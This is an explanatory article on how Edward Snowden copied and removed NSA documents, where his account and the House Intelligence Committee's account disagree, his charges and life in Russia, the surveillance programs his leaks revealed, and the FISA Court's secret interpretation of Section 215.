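Snowden reached Hawaii at the end of March 2012. He worked in the "tunnel" at Kunia, an underground complex the government built during the Second World War to assemble aircraft. Most of the NSA's staff had moved to a new building at the start of that year, but the technical support workers stayed behind. Snowden's supervisors considered his work adequate, though he often did not arrive until the afternoon.

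According to the House Intelligence Committee, Snowden began mass downloading on July 12, 2012. He used wget and a similar program, DownThemAll. Manning had to bring wget into her workplace on a disc, but both programs were already available on the NSA's classified networks because administrators had legitimate uses for them, such as copying many files over a slow or unreliable connection.

Like Manning, Snowden gave the program a list of addresses to fetch. Where the pages were numbered in order, he wrote a short script that counted upward to generate the addresses. The committee found that none of this took advanced computer skills. He collected everything the programs could reach on the NSA's internal sites and on the classified sites of other intelligence agencies, and the committee found that he did not target material about privacy or civil liberties.

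He then used his administrator's rights to search colleagues' personal network drives and copied what interested him. Some of these drives belonged to people involved in filling a job he had applied for, and he searched those for personnel files and records of hiring and promotion decisions. It is hard to see how these searches served the public interest.

At first, Snowden kept what he gathered on his own network drive. In 2012 a fellow administrator noticed that he was using far more storage than most employees and asked him why. Snowden said he was downloading system patches, updates that repair or improve software. This was believable because his job included installing patches, and he had recently brought down network access at several sites with one. The colleague could not easily check the explanation without opening the files.

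The NSA's automatic monitoring missed the copying because Snowden's job included moving files between servers. A large transfer from his account was normal and did not set off the alerts for abnormal network traffic. The committee pointed out that he had permission to move large quantities of data within the network, but not to gather it for removal. The monitoring system could not distinguish between these purposes by measuring how much data he moved.

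### The workstation

After collecting the files on a classified drive, Snowden still had to get them out of the building. The NSA logged every action on an ordinary desktop computer while it was connected to the network, and he knew that an attempt to remove data would alert security staff.

In late August 2012 he asked for what the NSA called a "thin-on-thick" machine. A thick client is a normal desktop computer with its own processor and hard drive. A thin client is little more than a screen and keyboard, and the user's desktop runs on a distant server. The Hawaii site was moving from thick clients to thin ones, but it had recently bought many desktop computers and did not want to waste them. It set up some of them to act as thin clients, so the user had a full computer on the desk but used it only to run a virtual one.

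The committee wrote that this arrangement "opened up a loophole for Snowden to exploit", but censors removed the explanation of how he did so. The remaining text shows that he intended to transfer the files to removable media, such as discs or portable drives, and that there is no evidence the NSA knew about this weakness. Such machines were common in Hawaii, so he did not need special approval for one, and his request would have looked like an administrator asking for standard equipment.

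When Snowden changed jobs, his new desk at Booz Allen did not have this kind of machine, so he went back after hours to his old desk, a 20-minute drive away. The committee found no reason for these visits other than removing documents. The visits had less to do with his duties than almost anything he had done as an administrator, but he still had a clearance and was entering a building where he had worked for a year.

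### Booz Allen, a box in the mail and Hong Kong

While he was copying documents, Snowden was trying to become an NSA employee. In September 2012 he took a test for a job in the agency's hacking unit. The committee, citing a press interview with the NSA's deputy director, Rick Ledgett, wrote that Snowden had found the test and its answers among the documents he had already taken.

Snowden turned that job down over pay and started at Booz Allen in late March 2013. By his own account, he took the analyst's job partly to collect more evidence. In June he told the *South China Morning Post* that the position gave him access to lists of computers around the world that the NSA had hacked. The committee found that he removed many of the additional documents he could access in the new job.

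He had started looking for journalists well before this. In December 2012 he wrote to Glenn Greenwald, a columnist for *The Guardian*, under the name Cincinnatus and asked for an encryption key so that he could send documents securely. Greenwald did not know how to set this up. In January Snowden approached Laura Poitras, a documentary filmmaker, who then brought in the reporter Barton Gellman.

The documents reached the journalists in stages, according to *What happened to the Snowden archive* (2026), a Libroot.org article based on their published accounts. On March 31, 2013, Snowden sent Poitras a link to an encrypted file but no key to open it. On May 10 he mailed a box from Hawaii to an address in Brooklyn. Jessica Bruder, a journalist who had agreed to accept a package without knowing its contents, passed it unopened to another journalist, Dale Maharidge, who gave it to Poitras on May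 15. On May 21, from Hong Kong, Snowden sent Poitras and Gellman the keys to an archive of about 50,000 documents. That is a small fraction of the 1.5 million that officials believe he removed, though that figure is disputed.

On the day Poitras received the box, Snowden told his supervisor at Booz Allen that he needed two weeks of unpaid leave for medical treatment. He had previously said he had epilepsy, though according to the committee he never produced a diagnosis. He left for Hong Kong four days later. He did not tell his girlfriend where he was going, or his mother, who was visiting Hawaii.

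The leave, which ended on Friday, May 31, gave him a head start. Booz Allen began looking for him the following Monday and reported him to NSA security on June 5, the same day *The Guardian* published its first story from his documents.

### Where Snowden's account differs

Snowden's memoir, *Permanent Record* (2019), describes much of the same copying as a by-product of an office project. He wrote that he built a system called Heartbeat, which automatically gathered documents from the intelligence agencies' internal sites so that staff could read them in one place. By his account, nearly all the documents he gave to journalists came through it. An administrator elsewhere noticed the system copying every record in his database, blocked it and demanded an explanation, but became curious once Snowden showed him how it worked. Snowden wrote that he later carried the files out on memory cards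 small enough to hide in a Rubik's Cube.

The memoir's account is compatible with much of the committee's. In both, Snowden automated the collection and satisfied a colleague who asked about it. The memoir makes the collection sound more like authorized work, but the committee's evidence about personal drives and hiring files is hard to reconcile with a project for sharing documents.

Accounts conflict more sharply over whether Snowden used his colleagues' credentials. In November 2013 Reuters reported that he might have persuaded 20 to 25 co-workers to give him their logins and passwords. In an online question-and-answer in January 2014, Snowden called the report wrong and said he had never stolen passwords or tricked "an army of co-workers". The next month NBC News reported on an NSA memorandum to Congress that implicated three people: a civilian employee who had resigned, and an active-duty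 service member and a contractor who had lost access to NSA facilities. According to the NSA, the civilian had admitted to the FBI that he let Snowden use his digital certificate to reach information closed to Snowden. The NSA also said that the civilian had typed his password at Snowden's computer, and that Snowden had captured it without his knowledge.

The committee relied on this memorandum and on an NSA briefing from July 2013. It wrote that Snowden had asked "several" colleagues for credentials, that they did not know what he planned, and that one of them lost his clearance and resigned. Snowden denied a claim about a much larger number of colleagues, so his denial does not clearly contradict a claim about a few. The resignation is good evidence that at least one colleague helped him. It is less certain that Snowden captured the password secretly, because the only public evidence is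 the NSA's summary of what an employee in serious trouble told investigators.

They also disagree about his motive. Kuzmarov, in *Edward Snowden, John Kiriakou and Daniel Hale Top List of Whistleblowers*, an article that argues for pardons, repeats the explanation from Snowden's memoir that he decided to act after James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, lied to Congress in March 2013 about the collection of Americans' data. The committee replied that the mass downloading had started eight months earlier. Snowden had also contacted Greenwald and Poitras before Clapper testified. The testimony may have removed his last doubts, but it cannot explain why he started downloading the documents.

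The committee pointed to a workplace quarrel instead. After the failed patch in June 2012, an NSA manager sent a sarcastic email asking which administrator had installed it. Snowden replied to everyone and copied an executive several levels higher. Another official reprimanded him on June 22, and he apologized three days later. Snowden began downloading documents less than three weeks after the apology.

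The timing suggests a link to the quarrel, but the committee's own witnesses gave conflicting accounts of Snowden's views on surveillance. A co-worker from an earlier posting recalled him saying that the government had gone too far with surveillance, which suggests that he had objections before the quarrel. A colleague in Hawaii recalled that he had no qualms about the legality of the NSA's work. His complaints to officials are also disputed and do not settle the question of his motive. He may have acted out of both grievance and principle, and the public evidence does not show which mattered more in July 2012.

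### The charges and his life in Russia

Federal prosecutors in Virginia filed a criminal complaint against Snowden on June 14, 2013, while he was in Hong Kong. They charged him with theft of government property and two Espionage Act offenses: giving national defense information to people not entitled to it, and disclosing classified information about communications intelligence. Each charge carries up to ten years in prison, and none requires proof that he worked for a foreign government.

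Snowden has said he would return to the United States if a court let him argue to a jury that his disclosures served the public. Judges have generally not allowed that defense in Espionage Act cases, so a trial would probably be decided by whether he handed over the documents, which he admits.

He flew to Moscow on June 23 with Sarah Harrison of WikiLeaks. The committee wrote that he "failed to appear" on a flight to Havana the next day. Snowden says the United States had canceled his passport, so he could not travel on. He remained out of public view until August 1, when Russia granted him asylum and he left the airport. Russia gave him a three-year residence permit in 2014 and permanent residence in 2020.

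The government also sued Snowden over his book *Permanent Record* because he had not submitted the manuscript for the review that his secrecy agreements with the CIA and NSA required. In December 2019 a federal judge ruled for the government, and the following year the court awarded it more than $5 million from the book and his paid speeches.

Vladimir Putin made Snowden a Russian citizen by decree on September 26, 2022. Snowden took the oath and received his Russian passport on December 2, according to Fakti.bg. Citizenship protected him more firmly than asylum had, since the Russian constitution forbids extraditing citizens. His critics often point out that it also tied him more closely to a government with extensive surveillance of its own.

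Lenta.ru's *Адвокат рассказал о получении российского гражданства женой и детьми Сноудена* (2026) reported that Snowden was still living in Moscow in late October 2026. His lawyer, Anatoly Kucherena, said that Snowden's wife, Lindsay Mills, and their children were applying for Russian citizenship through the ordinary procedure. Mills had applied in January 2025.

A presidential pardon could end the criminal case against Snowden without a trial. Donald Trump once called him a traitor, but said in 2020 that he would consider pardoning him. The idea resurfaced during Trump's second term, but Net.hr's *Trump će otvoriti Pandorinu kutiju ako povuče ovaj potez* found no reliable evidence that his staff had considered a specific plan. Trump signed another 63 pardons and commutations on December 3, 2026, and the Los Angeles Times article *Trump signs 63 pardons and commutations* (2026) did not name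 Snowden among the recipients.

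## Which surveillance programs did Snowden's documents reveal?

The journalists who received Snowden's archive reported on dozens of programs, but most of the debate since has been about a few of them. Some collected Americans' data, either by design or as a predictable side effect. Others were for spying on foreigners, which is the NSA's ordinary work. Many people who welcomed the stories about Americans' data thought the stories about foreign espionage were unjustified.

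The programs can be grouped largely by the legal authority behind them. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, passed after the September 11 attacks, let the government ask the FISA Court to order a business to hand over records. Section 702, which Congress added to FISA in 2008, let the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without individual warrants. Executive Order 12333, which President Ronald Reagan signed in 1981, governs most of what the NSA collects outside the United States, and no court approves that collection when the targets are foreigners.

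| Program | What it did | Main authority | Americans' data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone records | Collected call records in bulk from American phone companies | Section 215 | Collected by design |
| PRISM | Collected targets' messages from online services | Section 702 | Swept in when an American wrote to a target |
| Upstream | Picked targets' calls and messages out of cable traffic | Section 702 | Swept in, sometimes with no target taking part |
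| XKeyscore | Searched intercepted internet traffic | Depended on the data's source, often Executive Order 12333 | Swept in |
| Tempora | Stored traffic from cables landing in Britain | British law | Swept in |
| MUSCULAR | Copied traffic between Google's and Yahoo's data centers | Executive Order 12333 | Swept in |
| Bullrun | Weakened or got around encryption | General foreign-intelligence powers | Made less secure |
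| Leaders' phones | Intercepted the calls of foreign heads of government | Executive Order 12333 | Rarely involved |

### The telephone records program

Greenwald reported in *NSA collecting phone records of millions of Verizon customers daily* that the Verizon order covered all calls in the company's systems, both within the United States and between the United States and other countries, and required new records every day. The order applied to the part of Verizon that serves businesses and ran until July 19, according to Marketplace's *NSA collecting millions of Verizon Business phone records* (2013).

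This order was one of a long series sent to several companies. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) gives the fullest public account of them. The board is an independent, bipartisan agency within the executive branch, and its five members had access to classified files and watched the NSA demonstrate the system. According to the report, the government asked the court to renew the program about every 90 days. The FBI signed the applications, as the law required, but the records went to the NSA. The court set the rules in one main order and sent a separate order to each phone company, which could not tell its customers about it. For the next 90 days, the companies sent each day's new records to the NSA. The vast majority were for calls between two people inside the United States, including local calls.

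A call record held roughly what appears on a phone bill: the two numbers and the date, time and length of the call. It could also include a calling card number or a mobile phone's unique serial number. It did not contain the conversation or the subscriber's name and address, although the government could match a number to a name with a reverse directory or a subpoena. The board found that, before sending the data, the companies removed the record of which cell tower a phone had used, although a photo caption in *The Guardian*'s story listed location data. A landline's area code or the segment of line that carried a call could still show roughly where a caller was.

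The NSA kept the records for five years, and analysts could query them only by starting from a "seed", usually a telephone number. One of 22 designated officials first had to find a reasonable, articulable suspicion that the number was associated with a terrorist organization named in the court's orders. For example, one intelligence report might show that a man had emailed a known terrorist about an attack, and another might give his phone number. No judge reviewed the individual decisions. An approval lasted a year, or six months if the NSA believed that an American used the number.

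The software then built a chain of contacts outward from the seed. Numbers that had called the seed or received a call from it were one "hop" away, their contacts were two hops away, and the contacts of those contacts were three hops away, where the search had to stop. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board showed how quickly the chain grows with an example in which each number has 75 contacts not already in the chain. The first hop reaches 75 numbers, the second 75 × 75 = 5,625, and the third 75 × 75 × 75 = 421,875. An analyst could therefore start from one suspicious number and get records involving more than 420,000 telephone numbers, almost all belonging to people nobody suspected of anything.

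From 2012 the court also allowed the NSA to run these searches automatically on every approved seed and put the results in a database called the corporate store. Analysts could search the store for any number they had a valid foreign intelligence reason to look up, without showing a link to terrorism. The court's orders did not require the NSA to log those searches, though the agency's other rules might have. The NSA used nearly 300 seeds in 2012, so the board estimated that the store would hold records involving over 120 million telephone numbers. That estimate is probably too high because it assumes that no two people in a chain share a contact and that no two chains overlap. Friends and relatives tend to call the same people, and technicians also removed some very busy numbers. Even a store a tenth of that size would hold records on millions of people who were two or three steps from a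 suspect.

### How useful were the telephone records?

After the disclosures, intelligence officials listed 54 counterterrorism cases in which Section 215 or Section 702 had "contributed to a success story". Only 12 involved the telephone records. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board examined each of the 12 and found none in which the records directly helped to discover or stop a plot. In five cases, the records helped show that a foreign suspect or plot had no American contacts, and in seven they added or confirmed details about people the government already knew of. In four, the NSA passed numbers to the FBI quickly when an attack seemed possible, and in one the records arguably helped identify an unknown suspect. Some cases fell into more than one of these categories.

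The case officials cited most often was a plan to bomb the New York subway in September 2009. The NSA was monitoring the email of an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan when someone in the United States urgently asked him for advice on mixing explosives. The FBI identified the sender as Najibullah Zazi, who lived near Denver, and followed him as he drove to New York. Zazi learned that the authorities were watching him, abandoned the plan and flew home, where agents arrested him. The telephone records produced one concrete result, a previously unknown number for his associate Adis Medunjanin. The FBI already knew about Medunjanin from other sources and did not arrest him until January 2010.

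The records arguably helped to find only one suspect, Basaaly Moalin of San Diego. In 2007 the NSA told the FBI that his phone number was indirectly linked to a number in Somalia connected with al-Shabaab, an Islamist armed group. The FBI then reopened an earlier investigation of Moalin that it had closed. In 2013 a jury convicted him and three other men of sending the group money. The board thought the FBI might have found him anyway, because his number had already come up in other open investigations.

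The board's majority concluded that it had "not identified a single instance" in which the program made a concrete difference to an investigation of a threat to the United States. This was partly because an analyst had to start from a phone number already under suspicion, and the government could usually have obtained that number's records with an order aimed at it alone. Bulk collection was faster and reached further back in time, but the board found no case in which either advantage had mattered. The board accepted that the program could save investigators time by showing that a plot involved no one in the United States, but doubted that this justified keeping the whole country's call records.

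### PRISM, from certification to storage

PRISM collects the contents of messages as well as data about them, but it starts from chosen targets. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2014) describes how this worked at the time. Once a year, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence signed certifications that named the kinds of information the government wanted, such as information about international terrorism or weapons of mass destruction, but not the people it would monitor. The FISA Court reviewed the certifications, the targeting procedures for choosing people, and the minimization procedures for handling what the NSA learned about Americans.

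The two officials then sent written directives to American communications companies, compelling them to help. A company could challenge a directive in the FISA Court. Once the directives were in place, the NSA could add targets without returning to the court. For each target, an analyst had to conclude that the person was a foreigner outside the United States who was likely to have, send or receive a certified type of information. The target did not have to be a terrorist, a spy or a criminal, and could be someone who merely knew a suspect.

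The analyst also needed a selector, meaning an address or number that the target used. A word such as "bomb" or a person's name could not be a selector, because many people could use the same word or share the name. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board gave the example of John Target, an imaginary foreigner who uses an American company's email service to discuss terrorism. The NSA approves his email address as a selector, and the FBI passes it to the company on the NSA's behalf. The company hands over everything sent to or from the address until the government withdraws the request. The NSA receives all of it, and the CIA and FBI may get copies of some.

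The messages went into databases that trained analysts could search. Under the 2014 rules, the NSA and CIA generally had to delete unreviewed material within five years after the certification expired, but they could keep messages with intelligence value indefinitely. The NSA was also supposed to destroy Americans' messages that were clearly irrelevant. It rarely did, because an analyst first had to decide that a message was useless to everyone in the agency, now and in the future.

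By 2011 the government was collecting more than 250 million internet communications a year, 91 percent of them through PRISM. It estimated that it targeted 89,138 people in 2013. A Justice Department review found that 0.4 percent of the NSA's targeting decisions had selected an American or someone who was in the United States at the time. That rate is low for a program of this size, but it counts only targeting mistakes and leaves out Americans who wrote to a properly chosen target.

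### Where the "direct access" story came from

On June 6, 2013, *The Guardian* and *The Washington Post* reported that PRISM gave the NSA direct access to the systems of nine companies, including Microsoft, Google, Facebook and Apple. The companies denied it. Some said they had never heard of PRISM, which was believable because the name was internal to the government and would not have appeared in a request for a customer's messages.

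The error came from an NSA training presentation. One slide described PRISM as "collection directly from the servers" of the nine companies, and the reporters took this as a technical description. The same slide described upstream as collection from cables as data flowed past. The slide was probably contrasting two places to get messages, the companies that hold people's accounts and the cables that carry their traffic. *The Post* soon revised its story to acknowledge that the slide might have been imprecise. It cited another classified document, which described instructions going to equipment at company-controlled sites rather than directly to the companies' servers.

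Under the procedure the board described, the government had to name an address, and the company had to supply the messages for that address. Direct access would have let an NSA analyst look through any customer's account without the company's knowledge. Even without direct access, the procedure was a serious matter for anyone who wrote to a foreigner, because no judge approved the particular target and the company could not tell its customer.

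### Upstream

Some of the people the NSA wants to monitor use foreign email services, which the US government cannot compel to cooperate, but much of their traffic crosses American networks. For upstream collection, the NSA sent selectors to the companies that run the internet's main cables and switches. Equipment filtered out traffic that appeared to be entirely domestic, then scanned the rest and kept only what contained a selector. In 2011 the NSA was acquiring about 26.5 million internet transactions a year this way. The companies also supplied telephone calls to and from targets' numbers.

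Upstream reached Americans in ways that PRISM did not. One was "about" collection, in which the NSA acquired an email because a target's address appeared in its text, even though the target had neither sent nor received it. If a person in Chicago emailed a friend in Miami and mentioned a target's address, a filter was supposed to discard the message because both people were in the United States. The filter could fail if the email traveled through a foreign server. The FISA Court estimated in 2011 that the NSA might be collecting tens of thousands of wholly domestic communications a year.

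The other problem was that the equipment captured whole transactions, which can bundle many messages, as when a webmail service sends the contents of an inbox to a user's screen. If one message in the bundle contained a selector, the NSA collected them all. About a tenth of upstream internet transactions contained multiple messages. The court estimated from a sample the NSA had checked by hand that at least 1.3 million of these transactions a year belonged to foreigners abroad who were not targets, and that 7,000 to 8,000 belonged to people in the United States. The agency could not tell where the user was for another 97,000 to 140,000. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board wrote that no filter could reliably separate the messages because internet services kept changing how they packaged data. The NSA had to hold the riskiest bundles in a restricted database and delete most upstream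 internet data after two years.

### Incidental collection and searches for Americans

When the NSA collects an American's message because the other person is a target, officials call the collection "incidental". The government expects this to happen and often wants it, although the word suggests a rare accident. Officials told the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board that a terrorism suspect's communications with people inside the United States were some of the most important the program found. The NSA collected Zazi's emails to the courier in Pakistan incidentally.

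Ordinary wiretaps also pick up innocent people, but in those cases a judge has found probable cause to believe that the target is a criminal or a foreign power's agent. Under Section 702, the government could target a foreign businessman or academic for what he knew, so more innocent Americans were likely to be in touch with a target. The board could not say how many Americans' messages the government held because nobody had counted them, but it noted that even a small share of 250 million communications could be a large number. It also pointed out that the government could not use the program to collect all of an American's email, which would make it a poor tool for the kind of spying on domestic activists that led Congress to pass FISA in 1978.

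Once the messages were in a database, analysts could search them for a particular American, for example by email address. Such a search of Section 702 data is called a U.S.-person query. It collects nothing new, but critics call it a backdoor search because the government could not have targeted that American under Section 702 and could usually have wiretapped them only with a judge's approval. The law firm ZwillGen, in *The PCLOB Report On Section 702* (2014), used the phrase "back door loophole" and noted that the board's members disagreed about whether to change the rules for these searches.

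The agencies used such queries very differently.

- The NSA approved 198 American identifiers in 2013 for searching the content of messages, and made about 9,500 searches of metadata. It could not use Americans' identifiers to search upstream internet data at all.
- The CIA made about 1,900 content searches. Analysts had to write down a foreign intelligence reason for each one but did not need approval beforehand.
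- The FBI did not count its searches for Americans. Agents searched Section 702 data whenever they opened a national security investigation, and sometimes in ordinary criminal cases.

The board called the number of FBI searches "substantial". The bureau said a search in an ordinary criminal case was extremely unlikely to find anything, which may be true, but it had kept no figures to show this. The FBI's searches raise the hardest problem because the bureau can investigate and arrest Americans, and its rules let agents look for evidence of a crime as well as foreign intelligence.

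### How useful was Section 702?

The board viewed Section 702 much more favorably than the telephone records program. In about 30 of the cases it reviewed, information from Section 702 first alerted the government to an unknown terrorist or plot, and in about 20 the information supported an existing investigation. The cases led to well over 100 arrests. Around 40 of the cases concerned people and plots entirely outside the United States, and about 15 had some American connection. By 2014, more than a quarter of the NSA's reports on international terrorism drew on Section 702.

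One case that the board could discuss publicly began with an extremist in Yemen whose email the NSA was monitoring. He was in contact with Khalid Ouazzani, a man in Kansas City. The FBI found that Ouazzani's associates had once begun planning to bomb the New York Stock Exchange but had abandoned the plan. When the NSA then searched its telephone records for the men's numbers, it found only connections that the FBI had discovered independently. In the subway case, too, the lead came from monitoring one person's email, and the country's call records added little.

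Most of the evidence remains classified, so outsiders must rely heavily on the word of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. The board is more credible because a majority of its members had rejected the government's claims about the telephone records earlier that year. But the public cases do not fully show why the government needed Section 702's looser standard. An al-Qaeda courier, for example, would probably have met the probable-cause test for an ordinary FISA order. The board accepted that this might be true in some cases, but replied that an application often took weeks and that the government could not have prepared one for each of its tens of thousands of targets.

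The board's 2014 reports covered only these two programs. The board published no comparable findings on XKeyscore, Tempora, MUSCULAR or Bullrun, so claims about their value rest mainly on the agencies' own statements.

### XKeyscore, Tempora and MUSCULAR

XKeyscore is a system for searching internet traffic that the NSA and its partners have already intercepted. *The Guardian* described it in July 2013 from training slides dated 2008, when it ran on more than 700 servers at about 150 sites around the world. Each site typically kept content for three to five days and metadata for 30 days, because there was too much traffic to store for longer. An analyst could send one search to all the sites and save anything useful in a longer-term database.

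An analyst could search without a known address, for example by looking for people who used encryption in a certain country or wrote in a language unusual for their location. This helped find suspects nobody had identified, but it also meant looking through the traffic of many people who were not suspects. The analyst entered a reason for the search in a form, and the slides showed no step requiring a judge or supervisor to approve it first.

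In his first video interview, Snowden said that from his desk he could wiretap anyone, even a federal judge or the president, if he had their personal email address. The NSA replied that it limited access to XKeyscore and audited searches, and the Republican chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, Mike Rogers, called Snowden's claim impossible. They disagreed partly because the rules prohibited an analyst from searching for an American in this way, while the slides suggest that the software would accept the address. "Anyone" was an exaggeration, because a search would find something only if the person's traffic had passed a collection site in the last few days.

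Tempora was a British program that stored traffic in a similar way. Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), the NSA's British counterpart, tapped fiber-optic cables where they came ashore in Britain, as many cables between Europe and North America do. The companies that ran the cables helped. *The Guardian* reported in June 2013 that GCHQ had tapped more than 200 cables and could process data from at least 46 at a time. It discarded bulky traffic such as film downloads and kept the content of the rest for three days and the metadata for 30. About 300 GCHQ analysts and 250 from the NSA searched the results.

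The British government relied on a law from 2000 that let a minister sign a broad warrant for communications with at least one end outside Britain. This surveillance could also capture messages between people in Britain, because an email between two people in London may travel through a server abroad. The FISA Court in the United States did not supervise the British collection, though NSA analysts could use it.

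In October 2013, *The Washington Post* reported that MUSCULAR, a joint operation of the NSA and GCHQ, had tapped private cables outside the United States that carried data between Google's data centers and between Yahoo's. Both companies keep copies of customers' data in several countries to guard against loss and to load pages quickly. In 2013 they encrypted much of the traffic between users and their websites, but not all of the traffic between their own data centers. An NSA sketch used a smiley face to mark the point where Google removed the encryption. In one 30-day period around the end of 2012, the operation sent more than 181 million new records to NSA headquarters, including content and metadata.

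The NSA could already obtain messages from Google and Yahoo through PRISM, but only for addresses it had approved under Section 702. MUSCULAR took place abroad, where Executive Order 12333 applied. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board noted in general terms that collection under this order could capture the same communications as Section 702 without FISA's detailed restrictions. The NSA denied that it was using the order to avoid the law. Still, the intercepted data was bound to include Americans' mail, because the companies might copy an Ohio user's account to a data center in Europe. Of the programs that operated abroad, MUSCULAR is perhaps the hardest to describe as ordinary foreign espionage, because the NSA was secretly tapping American companies that it could have compelled to cooperate.

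### Bullrun

Bullrun was the NSA's effort to read encrypted communications, which *The Guardian*, *The New York Times* and ProPublica revealed in September 2013. Codebreaking is one of the agency's oldest jobs, but engineers were alarmed that it had also tried to weaken commercial products before they were sold. A budget document described a project costing about $250 million a year to influence the design of commercial technology, sometimes without its makers' knowledge. The agency also stole encryption keys, obtained them through court orders and used powerful computers to break weak systems.

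The best-known example was Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that the NSA had promoted and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets technical standards for the US government, approved in 2006. Encryption software uses random numbers to make keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. In 2007, two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever chose the generator's two fixed values could also know a secret number linking them. With that number and a short stretch of output, an eavesdropper could calculate the generator's internal state and predict its later output. *The Times* reported that Snowden's documents appeared to confirm that the NSA had planted the weakness. The evidence is circumstantial, since no one has published the secret number. Within days of the report, the institute advised against using the generator, and it later withdrew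 it.

Snowden said that strong encryption still worked if people set it up properly, and that the NSA often got around it by attacking the computer at either end. The documents did not show that encryption had failed in general. Bullrun is hard to classify as foreign or domestic because its targets were foreign, but American banks, hospitals and companies used the same products. Any criminal or foreign intelligence service that discovered a deliberate weakness could also exploit it.

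### Allied leaders and ordinary espionage

In September 2013 the Brazilian network Globo reported that the NSA had intercepted the communications of Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff, and of Enrique Peña Nieto while he was running for president of Mexico. The next month the German government said it had information that the agency might have monitored Chancellor Angela Merkel's mobile phone. *Der Spiegel*, which had brought the matter to the government, reported that her number had been on an NSA list since 2002. The magazine did not say this document came from Snowden, and some security specialists suspect a second source. *The Guardian* also published a 2006 memo from Snowden's archive about an American official who had given the NSA 200 phone numbers, including those of 35 world leaders. The memo said the numbers had produced little worth reporting.

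The White House said the United States was not monitoring Merkel and would not do so, but it did not deny having done so in the past. American law does not forbid spying on foreign leaders, including allies, and many governments do it. The stories embarrassed American diplomats without revealing any intrusion on Americans' rights. The same is true of Snowden's statement to the *South China Morning Post* in June 2013 that the NSA had hacked Tsinghua University in Beijing and Chinese mobile phone companies. China is a rival power, and its networks are among the most obvious targets for American signals intelligence.

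Some of Snowden's defenders refuse to judge his disclosures by the nationality of the people being monitored, because Germans and Brazilians who use the internet also have an interest in privacy. Obama partly accepted this in January 2014, when he ordered the intelligence agencies to include safeguards for personal information regardless of nationality and to make collection "as tailored as feasible". The privacy argument supports disclosing programs that collected data on large numbers of foreigners, such as Tempora and MUSCULAR. It is a much weaker defense of revealing which Chinese networks or foreign leaders the NSA had chosen to monitor, since critics of mass surveillance usually say they prefer such targeted collection.

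## How was mass collection approved in secret, and what was Congress told?

Anyone could read Section 215 of the Patriot Act before June 2013, but the digital-rights group EFF argued that its text gave no clue to how the government was using it. Critics call a public statute "secret law" when judges or officials have given it a binding interpretation that the public cannot read.

Secret law differs from a secret fact, such as the name of a person whose phone the FBI is tapping, and from a secret operation, such as the tap on Google's cables. Voters don't need to know whose phones the police are tapping to debate whether police should be able to tap phones with a judge's approval. But people who read Section 215 in 2012 could not have had a similar debate about call records, because they could not tell from the text that the rule covered their own calls.

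The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board made a similar distinction. It accepted that operational details should stay classified, but recommended that the government publish its interpretations of any statute it relied on for a continuing program that affected Americans. Publishing the interpretation behind the telephone program would have revealed that the program existed. That is a real drawback, but secrecy meant that the public could not object to the interpretation until someone leaked it.

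### How "relevant" came to cover nearly every call

The law behind Section 215 started out narrow. In 1998 Congress let the FBI ask the FISA Court for records from four kinds of business: common carriers such as airlines, places such as hotels, storage companies and vehicle rental firms. The FBI had to give specific facts suggesting the records concerned a foreign power or its agent. In 2001 Congress dropped both limits. In March 2006 it required the government to show reasonable grounds to believe the records were "relevant to an authorized investigation" other than a threat assessment, a preliminary inquiry the FBI can open without any particular evidence.

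The NSA had been collecting call records since 2001 under a secret order from President George W. Bush. While Congress debated the 2006 wording, executive branch lawyers were working out how to use the same statute as a new legal basis for that collection. No one mentioned this in the public debate. The government applied to the FISA Court in May 2006, and on May 24 Judge Malcolm Howard signed a ten-page order approving the program. He wrote no opinion explaining why the law allowed it.

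The court's first full explanation came more than seven years later, after Snowden's disclosures. In the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Amended Memorandum Opinion*, dated August 29, 2013, Judge Claire Eagan set out the reasoning, much of which came from the government's 2006 memorandum:

1. Members of terrorist groups use telephones, so records of their calls are somewhere in the phone companies' files.
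2. Nobody can know in advance which records those are.
3. The NSA can find them by tracing contacts outward from a suspicious number, but it can trace past contacts only if it has already stored the records. If it waited until it had identified a number, most of the history would be lost.
4. The NSA therefore needs to collect the records in bulk for this method to work.
5. Since it needs the whole collection to find the relevant records, the whole collection is relevant.

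The first four steps are fairly easy to accept, but the fifth turns a claim about what is useful to an investigator into a claim about what the statute means. Eagan supported this step by arguing that Congress had not defined "relevant", so the word had its ordinary, broad meaning of having some bearing on an investigation. She also compared Section 215 with the law prosecutors use to get phone records in criminal cases, which requires "specific and articulable facts" and records that are material as well as relevant. Because Congress had left both requirements out of Section 215, she inferred that it wanted a lower standard. In her view, the restrictions on how the NSA could use the records made up for how easily it could obtain them.

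Eagan saw no constitutional obstacle either. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court had held that the police did not need a warrant to record the numbers a robbery suspect dialed, because he had already revealed them to the phone company. She reasoned that since a single caller had no Fourth Amendment right in such records, collecting them from millions of callers did not create one.

### A court that hears one side

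The chief justice chooses the FISA Court's 11 judges from the federal trial courts. The government usually sends a draft application, which the judge and the court's staff lawyers review before it submits the final version. For the July 2013 renewal, Judge Eagan held a hearing and took sworn testimony from FBI and NSA staff, but no lawyer argued against the program.

One-sided hearings are normal for search warrants and wiretaps, since a suspect who knew of the application could destroy the evidence. But a defendant can often challenge an ordinary warrant later, when prosecutors use the evidence at trial. The millions of people in the telephone database had no such opportunity. Eagan counted a phone company's right to contest its order among the law's safeguards, but she noted that no company had ever challenged a Section 215 order of any kind. The companies had little reason to fight over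 records of other people's calls, and the orders barred them from telling their customers.

The lack of an opponent mattered in 2006. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board identified several difficulties that the government's memorandum did not discuss:

- The memorandum relied on a 2004 ruling that had allowed bulk collection of internet metadata, but only from channels that were relatively likely to carry terrorists' messages. The telephone program had no such limit.
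- Section 215 did not clearly let the court order a company to hand over records that did not exist yet, every day for 90 days.
- The statute described records that the FBI would receive, but these went to the NSA.
- Another law barred phone companies from giving customer records to the government except in listed circumstances, and a Section 215 order was not on the list.

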